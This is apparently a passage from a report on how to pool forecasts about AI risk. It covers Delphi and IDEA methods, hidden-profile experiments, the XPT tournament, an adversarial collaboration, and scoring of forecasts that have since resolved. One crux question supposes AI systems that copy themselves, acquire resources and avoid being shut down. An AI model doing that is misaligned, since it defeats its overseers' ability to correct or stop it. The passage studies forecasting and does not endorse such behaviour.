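Karger and colleagues found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts, which counts somewhat against their being an informed minority. Someone with secret evidence should expect others to lack it and so to give very different forecasts, as the two dissenters in the ten-person example expect.

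However, an argument can be public and sound and still fail to persuade. Someone who finds it obvious may expect others to accept it, which is another case of the curse of knowledge. People can also misjudge others' opinions while understanding their arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that concerned and skeptical forecasters in a later project could summarize each other's arguments well but still disagreed.

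### When a prediction about the panel looks like a probability

A question in the institute's LEAP survey used a similar idea. It described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The institute wanted to score the answers, but people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. So it asked respondents what percentage of LEAP panelists would then choose each scenario as the best match.

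The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The report originally presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario. A footnote described a different question, the probability that panelists would choose each scenario.

Two readers objected that these are different quantities. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of panelists to recognize it, and if it does not, 20% will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is

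0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%.

That is the best answer under the squared-error scoring that LEAP used. If the institute had scored absolute errors instead, the best answer would have been 20%, because that is the share the expert thinks most likely. Under squared-error scoring, an expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would believe that rapid progress had only about a 4% chance.

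Respondents may not have done any of this arithmetic. The question was more than three pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one respondent later said he had misread it. Some people probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others a prediction about the panel, so nobody can convert the average back into a probability with any confidence. One of the critics also complained that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. That could have led respondents to expect more progress.

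The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself because asking about the panel gave them something they could score, and because they trusted the panel's collective judgment in 2030 more than any individual's. They gave the example of a stubborn expert, Bob, who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Bob's verdict in 2030 would be worthless, but he might still predict his colleagues' answers well, and the institute could reward him for that. The researchers also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, each of which relied on several pieces of evidence.

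The critic who set out the arithmetic accepted that the mistake did not undermine the report as a whole, but replied that one question cannot separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that everyone will recognize those odds, or may think that panelists will answer at random. The critic suggested asking first for each person's own probability, and then for predictions about the panel that the institute could score later. This is close to the pairing that Karger and colleagues recommended in 2022, and it would have given readers the probability they were looking for.

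## Structured discussion among forecasters

Without a long record of similar questions, none of the methods described so far can show whether the two dissenters in the ten-person panel saw sound test results or misleading ones. A conversation might settle this in minutes. The two could describe what they saw, and one of the other eight could ask whether the test questions had leaked into the training data. The eight would have good reason to move towards 60% if the questions hadn't leaked, and the two would go back to 5% if they had.

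In real discussions, people often defer to the majority, discuss facts that everyone already knows, or argue for months without changing their minds. Organizers have therefore tried to control what panel members learn about each other's views, and when.

### The Delphi method

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the best-known procedure, the Delphi method, at the RAND Corporation. Panel members send their estimates to a coordinator, who returns an anonymous summary, sometimes with the reasons people gave. Members can then revise their estimates. After two or more rounds, the coordinator takes the mean or median of the final estimates. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague and to change one's mind without embarrassment.

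In a 1951 experiment, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven specialists how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut US munitions production by a given amount. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five rounds, they ranged from 167 to 360, but nobody could check whether the later estimates were more accurate.

Later experiments used questions with known answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi panels were more accurate than a simple average of independent estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about equal in two. Delphi panels also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, worse in one and tied in two. These studies show that the procedure usually helps a little, but many of them asked students general-knowledge questions, so they don't show how well it works with specialists who have different evidence.

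### Sharing numbers and sharing reasons

A Delphi coordinator can send panelists only the group's numbers or also people's reasons, and the choice matters a great deal when a minority is better informed. Suppose the coordinator tells the ten-person panel only that the median is 5%, and in each round everyone moves 30% of the way towards it. After three rounds, the eight people at 5% haven't moved, the other two have fallen from 60% to 24%, and the panel's mean has fallen from 16% to 8.8%. The panel agrees more, but the two dissenters' effect on the mean has shrunk by about two thirds.

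If the coordinator reports the mean instead, and everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards it, the mean stays at 16%. It rises only if the eight move a larger fraction of the way than the two. Dalkey expected something like this in practice, because people who know the answer should hold firm while those who are guessing should move, but a stubborn member with bad evidence would also hold firm.

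In 1996 Rowe and Wright compared people who revised their forecasts after seeing the panel's median, after reading other members' reasons, or with no feedback. Those who read reasons were the least likely to change their forecasts. When they did, they tended to move closer to the truth, and their accuracy improved the most.

In a later experiment by Rowe, Wright and Andrew McColl, the people with the best first-round forecasts changed their minds least, as Dalkey had expected. But the majority pulled the minority towards its view even when the majority was wrong, and this happened whether people saw numbers or reasons.

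Reasons seem to persuade best when listeners can check them. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six. One person who sees the solution can show it to the others, who can confirm it for themselves. Forecasters can't check an argument about what AI systems will want in 2070 in the same way. So a minority that shares its reasons can move a majority that wouldn't defer to its forecasts alone, but only if the majority can verify those reasons.

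### The IDEA protocol

Researchers at the University of Melbourne and their colleagues built a modified Delphi method around structured discussion, called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each member first studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. A facilitator then shows everyone's answers under code names and leads a discussion of the evidence, the wording of the question and the reasons for unusual answers. The members don't have to agree. Each then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator averages these.

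Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 with 76 people in eight groups, who estimated 14 future quantities and events on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' averages were nearly always more accurate than the individuals' estimates, and the second round improved on the first. Part of the gain came from clearing up ambiguous questions. But every group followed the full protocol, so some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the questions twice.

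Joaquin Navajas and colleagues found a larger benefit in an audience of 5,180 people who first answered questions such as the height of the Eiffel Tower on their own, then agreed on answers in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of independent answers. Because the groups were separate, a mistake in one discussion could not spread to the others.

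The Good Judgment Project put its forecasters into teams, but *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* reports that choosing good forecasters for those teams improved accuracy more than anything else the project did. An organizer with a limited budget should probably spend it on recruiting good forecasters before paying for a facilitator.

### What groups leave out

Even in a friendly, well-run discussion, a group can miss what one member knows. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus gave groups of four students descriptions of three imaginary candidates for student body president, with 16 facts about each. Candidate A was the best, with eight favorable facts and four unfavorable ones. B and C had four of each, and the remaining facts were neutral. When every member read all the facts, 83% of the groups chose A.

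In other groups, each member read only ten facts about each candidate. All four members saw A's four unfavorable facts, but each saw a different two of the eight favorable ones. They all saw B's four favorable facts, but each saw only one of the four unfavorable ones. Together, the members still had all the information, so they could have worked out that A was best. About a quarter of the members preferred A before the discussion, and only 24% of the groups chose A after it. Most of the other groups chose B.

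Psychologists call this set-up a hidden profile because the members can see the right answer only when they combine what each of them alone knows. Osipov and Osipov's example is a small hidden profile in which one expert has ruled out hypothesis A and another has ruled out B.

Widely known facts come up more often in discussion partly because more people can mention them. Suppose each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. In a group of four, a fact that everyone knows comes up 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, of the time, while a fact that only one person knows comes up 30% of the time. In the ten-person panel, a fact that everyone knows would come up 97% of the time, while the two dissenters' test results would come up only 51% of the time. Adding uninformed people to the panel widens this gap.

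A 2012 review by Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod covered 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. Groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. Meeting in person instead of through a computer made no difference.

Even when someone mentions a fact, others may not give it enough weight. Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt gave people part of the information, let them form a preference, and then showed them the rest. Many still missed the best option because they gave more weight to information that supported their first choice.

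Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **More orderly discussion.** Stasser and colleagues asked some groups to review the facts before stating preferences. The groups discussed more facts, but in groups of six the extra ones were mostly facts that everybody already had.
- **A belief that the answer can be found.** Stasser and Dennis Stewart gave groups a murder mystery with clues divided among the members. When they told groups that the clues were enough to identify the culprit, 67% succeeded, compared with 35% of groups they asked to judge who was the likeliest suspect.
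- **Known areas of expertise.** Groups brought up more unshared clues when everyone knew which member had extra information about which suspect. Telling only the members concerned did not help.
- **Early dissent.** In an experiment with 135 groups of three, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups whose members started out agreeing on a wrong answer almost never found the right one. Groups that started out divided did better, even if nobody had begun with the right answer, and better still if somebody had.
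- **Evidence before opinions.** Andreas Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt found that people paid less attention to new information if they had already learned which options the others preferred.

For a panel on AI, the simplest lesson is to tell everyone at the start which members have relevant private information. If eight forecasters know that their two colleagues have worked with an unreleased system, they can ask about it. Sharing evidence before estimates is harder to fit into Delphi or IDEA, which show people each other's estimates early on. An organizer could still collect private first estimates but circulate everyone's evidence before revealing them.

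Structured discussion doesn't help if confidentiality agreements prevent the informed members from sharing what they know. A similar problem arose in the XPT. A biology expert who took part recalled failing to convince the superforecasters of the danger from new biological techniques, partly because the tournament restricted sharing hazardous information.

### Four months of persuasion

The XPT is the largest test so far of whether discussion can bring forecasters together on AI risk. As Karger explained to Rodriguez and Harris, it had four stages:

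1. Each participant forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's answers.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the tournament's subjects. They discussed the questions online and revised.
3. The organizers merged the teams so that each included both kinds of forecaster, and the members revised again.
4. Each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could revise once more.

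Participants had to explain their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners received cash. This came close to rewarding persuasion, but a comment could also win votes by confirming what the team already believed.

| Median chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 | First stage | Last stage |
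|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% |

The gap roughly halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but it shrank much less in odds. The experts' odds went from about 13 times the superforecasters' to about eight times. The superforecasters also moved away from the experts. If the experts had shown them new evidence of danger, their median should have risen.

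Karger doubted that even the experts' change meant much. News about AI safety during those months may have caused it, and about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. He thought most of those who left would not have changed their forecasts much.

Some discussions were more productive than others. In one exchange that Karger described, an expert based a forecast on a risk estimate from a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and they made no progress. In other discussions, someone pointed out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised their forecast. The difference again seems to be between sharing numbers and sharing reasons, though these are anecdotes from discussions that ran to millions of words.

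### Why so few people changed their minds

The simplest explanation is that the participants didn't engage enough. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues collected complaints of this kind in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. One participant said comments and messages dwindled during the tournament. Another, Peter McCluskey, had spent so much time among people who took AI seriously that he was unprepared to explain to skeptics why he thought it was underhyped. He also noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise. Other participants recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. They also recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, everybody was tired and nothing required them to post.

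The design made this worse because participants also had to answer a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, which divided their attention between AI, the other catastrophe questions and dozens of other subjects. Karger said he would now ask fewer questions and structure the debates more. He also pointed out that critics can always say participants should have spent longer on a subject.

Karger and colleagues favor the explanation that people seek confirmation of their views more freely when no result will embarrass them soon. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that there was very little convergence on the short-run questions either. If distant deadlines were the main cause, people should have converged more on questions due within a year or two. The comparison is imperfect because the two sides disagreed less about the short run, so they had less room to converge.

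The two sides may also have started from different views about which kinds of argument to trust. If so, even a much better discussion would change little. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this next.

### Twenty-two people for eight weeks

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 skeptics, who had put the chance of AI-caused extinction below 1% in the XPT, and 11 concerned participants, whom the researchers expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. This partly addressed the complaint that the XPT had lacked people who could argue the case for concern well.

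This time the discussion was about AI alone. The skeptics read background material on AI risk and could question specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with one person from the other side, usually with a moderator, and tried to summarize that person's views. The median skeptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

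| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts of existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years), and none raised them. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the skeptics' arguments. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts and four lowered them, excluding one who corrected a typing error.

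The two sides seemed to understand each other. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, the concerned participants' version of the skeptical case closely matched the skeptics' own, and the reverse was mostly true. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary spotted one exception. The concerned group's list began with the claim that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, but the skeptics' summary of their case left it out. The skeptics argued that extinction would require many things to go wrong. The omission may matter because a person's starting assumption on this question could account for a large part of the gap between the two groups.

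The groups were close on some other questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. Over the next thousand years, the concerned group saw a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, and the skeptics saw a 30% chance. The groups were far apart on timing. The median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the skeptics.

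The two groups also trusted different kinds of argument. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave such reasoning more weight and often started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

One reader of the institute's summary thought the result counted against the concerned group, because a complicated argument that fails to persuade intelligent people with excellent forecasting records is probably too weak to overcome the poor record of complicated arguments about the future. Another pointed out that anyone who predicts a break with precedent has to rely on theory, since precedent can't support the prediction. Both points seem right, and the first would be decisive if the argument about AI were like Moshman and Geil's card puzzle, where a correct solution usually persuades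 people. But nobody can check most of the steps in the AI argument, so the skeptics' resistance is only moderate evidence that it is wrong. Their resistance is stronger evidence that the concerned group had no hidden fact to reveal, since eight weeks of questioning would probably have uncovered one.

Limited persuasion is common even when the two sides can run experiments together. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their critics. When asked whether anyone had changed their beliefs, about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

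### How much one answer could narrow the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the 22 participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. They chose 33 from about 250 ideas. For each question, participants estimated the chance of a "yes" and how high they would put the long-run risk if the answer were yes.

One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that leading systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Karger said the skeptics gave this about a 1% chance, but that such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about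 5%.

There is a mathematical reason to expect a small number, so it is not necessarily a sign of failure. Suppose one person puts the long-run risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both give some event a 20% chance.

| | Event happens (20%) | Event does not happen (80%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned person's forecast | 6.2% | 29.7% | 25% |
| Skeptic's forecast | 3.4% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Gap | 2.8 points | 29.3 points | 24 points |

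If the event happens, the two will nearly agree. But the expected gap is still 24 points, because a consistent forecaster can't expect to move in a particular direction. As long as the concerned person stays above the skeptic, learning the answer to a question can narrow the expected gap only if the two disagree about how likely that answer is. The 5% figure therefore doesn't show that the METR question was uninformative, or that the groups will still be far apart in 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would react to several surprises at once, which could move them much further.

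Participants on both sides also said they would learn a lot from knowing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because trusted colleagues changing their minds would be a sign of new evidence. Participants could also have been following their group, in which case the 22 forecasts contained fewer than 22 independent judgments.

### Conditional trees

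An organizer can look for such questions without holding a debate. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 specialists in AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each first estimated the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, then named events that would shift that estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The interviewer could then ask what would matter next if such an event happened, so the answers formed a branching tree. The researchers turned the results into 75 precise forecasting questions.

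Measuring a question's value required three probabilities from each forecaster: the chance of a "yes", the risk of extinction given a "yes", and the risk given a "no". A question has little value if the event would completely change a forecaster's mind but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would barely change their estimate of the risk.

The logarithmic score provides a natural way to combine the three numbers. Someone who believes a probability p expects a penalty of

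−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

A question's value is the share of a forecaster's expected penalty that learning the answer would remove. An oracle who revealed the final outcome would remove all of it, for a value of 100%. For the concerned person in the table above, the answer lowers the expected penalty from 0.562 to 0.533, so the question's value is about 5%. For the skeptic it is about 9%. Both people can therefore learn a good deal from the answer even if the expected gap between them stays the same.

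McCaslin and colleagues asked eight superforecasters to rate the new questions, and compared 13 of these questions with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

| Question | Average value, as a share of an oracle's |
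|---|---|
| Will AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffectual response, by 2050? | 6.3% |
| Will AI systems deprive many people of money, movement or votes by 2030? | 3.6% |
| Best of the popular questions (success in aligning very advanced AI) | 0.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to the websites, whose users choose questions because they find them interesting in themselves. With only eight raters, one person's unusual answers could also shift the averages considerably. The top question is informative partly because it is so close to the disaster itself, which also means a warning would be much less useful by the time the question resolved "yes".

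The interviews uncovered concerns that popular questions rarely covered. Actual harms from AI were the subject of 20% of the specialists' questions but only 7% of those on the websites. The specialists also cared more than the superforecasters about whether researchers had succeeded in aligning AI with human goals, while the superforecasters wanted to see concrete harm before they changed their minds. A debate focused on the evidence one side favors would do little to change the other side's views.

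The method is laborious, since it took more than 20 interviews and careful drafting. A small panel could use a simpler version by asking each dissenter what would bring them back to the majority's forecast, and asking the majority what would move them towards the dissenters. In the ten-person panel, the two dissenters might answer that they would return to 5% if the test questions had leaked. An organizer who thought there was a 50% chance of a leak would start from a forecast of 32.5%. Learning whether there was a leak would then be about 31% as valuable as knowing the final outcome, and five times as valuable as the best question in McCaslin and colleagues' comparison. Someone with access to the training data could check for a leak now, without waiting until 2030.

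## What the AI forecasts that have come due show

Some of the questions on which AI forecasting panels disagreed now have answers, so we can check which forecasters were closer and what the pooling methods would have produced. These questions cover technical progress and a few of its effects, mostly within one to three years. Their answers don't settle how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe.

### The XPT's first 38 answers

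By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known outcomes. These 38 questions covered subjects such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough that chance could explain it.

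The accuracy of a comparison sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations below that of the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile. But individual superforecasters and experts failed to beat two formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The formulas did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

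Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the largest gap between groups. For these questions, asking several people mattered much more than which group they came from. Even the medians did not beat the trend formula, and there is only weak evidence that they beat the no-change formula.

The institute also compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. But this is a limited test, because a person's overall score combines questions about AI with questions about carbon capture and weapons programs. Someone who understood AI unusually well could have done better on the handful of AI questions and lost that advantage on the rest.

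On AI, the two groups did differ. The table shows the probability each gave to four results that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
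| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off every time.

### Pooling the Olympiad forecasts

The table shows the probabilities that several methods would have produced if an organizer had used them in 2022 to combine the two groups' forecasts of Olympiad gold. It also gives the Brier score and logarithmic score for each method. Lower is better for both.

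| Method | Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters only | 2.3% | 0.95 | 3.8 |
| Experts only | 8.6% | 0.84 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the two groups | 5.5% | 0.89 | 2.9 |
| Pooled odds of the two groups | 4.5% | 0.91 | 3.1 |
| Mean, extremized by a factor of 2.5 | 0.08% | 1.00 | 7.1 |
| Experts, moved away from the superforecasters by a factor of 1.7 | 20% | 0.64 | 1.6 |

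Ordinary extremizing did worst by far. It would have turned a forecast of about one in 18 into one of about one in 1,250, for something that happened three years later. It would also have moved the forecasts for the other three results further from the truth, because both groups gave each result a probability below 50% and extremizing pushes forecasts away from 50%.

The method in the last row uses the superforecasters' 2.3% as the prior and treats the experts' higher figure as a sign of extra evidence. It did best here, but any method that raised the forecast would have looked good after the event happened. If no AI system had reached gold by 2025, the extremized forecast would have scored best.

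Over many similar questions, the extremized forecast of 0.08% would get a better logarithmic score than the plain 5.5% only if fewer than about 1.3% of the events occurred. Both groups thought Olympiad gold was more likely than that, so an organizer could have seen in 2022, without knowing the outcome, that extremizing was risky.

The Olympiad forecasts can't test the surprisingly popular answer or its probability versions, because the XPT collected meta-predictions only for dates after 2030.

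### Specialist knowledge or optimism

The experts thought each of the four AI results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the four ratios to get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

But all four results depended on how fast language models improved after 2022. How well a person guessed that would have determined how well they did on every question. If one cause explains all four results, they count as roughly one piece of evidence, with a ratio of about three, which is only a modest reason to lean towards the experts.

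The climate questions make it seem less likely that the experts' advantage came from knowledge. The institute asked what hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost and how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air.

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Outcome in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen cost per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured (million tonnes a year) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

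Both groups were too optimistic, and this time the experts were further off. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, compared with 32 times for the superforecasters.

In all six cases, the domain experts expected more technical progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate when progress was faster than either group expected, and less accurate when it was slower. We would see this pattern if experts simply tend to expect a lot from their own field, perhaps because people who expect a lot from a technology are more likely to choose to work on it.

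The AI experts and the climate experts were different people, so the climate experts' mistakes don't prove that the AI experts were lucky. The AI experts may have known about promising research that outsiders had missed. Still, optimism about one's own field explains all six results, while specialist knowledge explains only four. Giving experts more weight in 2022 would have improved the AI forecasts and worsened the climate ones.

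### A panel that already expected fast progress

The 2025 AI Digest survey asked a very different group for forecasts about the end of 2025. AI Digest recruited the 421 participants mostly through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed the answers with the survey's organizers.

About 73% of the participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. People with these views, who would have been a minority in the XPT, were the majority here.

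| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
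| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The median forecasts were very good for two benchmarks and reasonable for two others. Participants underestimated scores on Cybench, partly because some thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their systems look dangerous.

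The FrontierMath result involved some luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best reported score jumped from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual score, and the median from after it was about 10% above. Combined, the forecasts were almost exactly right because these errors offset each other. An organizer who sensibly dropped the outdated forecasts would have got a slightly less accurate forecast.

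The revenue forecast is an example of the shared-information problem. The survey gave everyone a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast of $16 billion implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. So the outdated number may explain about 40% of the error, and recruiting more participants would not have removed that part. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which almost nobody expected.

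Participants could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is close to the intended 80%. For revenue, only 58% did.

Survey participants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecast was 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. Extremizing by a factor of 2.5 would have improved the first two forecasts but lowered the third to 11%, enough to worsen the average Brier score from 0.26 to 0.30.

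### Early and late timelines

Epoch AI compared participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group forecast the five benchmarks slightly better, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. If early dates came from better knowledge of the technology, we might expect the early group to have done better.

The benchmark results do not favor 2030 over a later date for human-level AI. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by AI Futures Project, which helped run the survey, notes that the participants' median date was 2030 and that they were about right on the benchmarks. It says this would naively suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But people who expected a later date were also about right on the benchmarks.

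Track records on benchmarks, however long, can't settle disagreements about how close human-level AI is, partly because people can agree about benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI gives the example of two well-known forecasters, Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil. Erdil has argued that human-level AI is decades away, largely because he sees benchmark scores as a poor guide to how close it is. Someone with that view could predict next year's scores perfectly and still have no reason to change their mind.

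A few professional AI forecasters placed well. Ajeya Cotra, known for her work on AI timelines, came third, and three staff members of the AI Futures Project placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. That suggests some skill in short-run forecasting, although the comparison includes only staff who agreed to share their names. Each of the three staff members did worst on a question where they overestimated progress, either SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench.

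### Biology tests and laboratory work

Forecasts about AI and biology have gone wrong in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. The generalists gave similar answers.

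Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. In April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and the nonprofit SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. Because experts and generalists both expected a much later date, no way of weighting the two groups would have helped.

The two probabilities also imply that the experts thought AI was unlikely to pass the test. Someone who estimates the risk at 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes can't consistently give AI more than a 20% chance of passing. Even if the risk without a pass were zero, a higher chance would push the overall estimate above 0.3%. With the test passed, a decision-maker who trusted the panel would have a reason to use 1.5% instead of 0.3%. The panel also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus,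 the median risk estimate was 1.25%, and it fell to 0.4% with stronger protections on AI models and mandatory screening of orders for genetic material.

A later experiment showed that passing a written test is not the same as helping someone in a laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of each group would complete all three core tasks.

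| Median forecast | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work, but their forecasts were the furthest from the results. With only 17 virologists, the difference in accuracy between them and the other forecasters was not statistically significant, though the ranking of the groups stayed the same in most of the checks that Parry and colleagues ran.

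Most of the virologists' error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. They expected 30% to succeed with the internet alone, more than four times the actual share. This looks like the curse of knowledge, since people who have done the work for years may forget how hard it is for a beginner. The virologists' two medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. The virologists were arguably closer on how much AI multiplies a novice's chances.

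The experiment leaves some doubt about the right answer. About five people succeeded in one group and about four in the other. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports the trial, estimates that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI access also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. So AI may have helped somewhat, but on the full set of tasks it helped much less than most forecasters expected.

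The results changed forecasters' estimates of the wider danger only slightly. Among the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their probability of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately went from 0.18% to 0.10%. The whole panel's estimates also moved closer together, but its members had seen one another's forecasts as well as the results, and either could have caused this.

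These studies help explain a puzzling outcome in the AI Digest survey. OpenAI raised its models' rating for biological and related risks as a precaution. It reported having no definitive evidence that those models could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The higher rating settled the survey's question but did not measure what novices can do, so a forecaster could have correctly expected both the higher rating and the trial's finding of little effect. The trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

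### LEAP forecasts that events have overtaken

Many questions in LEAP, the institute's recurring expert survey, ask about 2030 or 2040, but events have already reached or passed several of the median forecasts.

| Question | Median forecasts | Events so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, by the end of 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 40.7% at the end of 2025; near-perfect scores on the harder Tier 4 in September 2026 |
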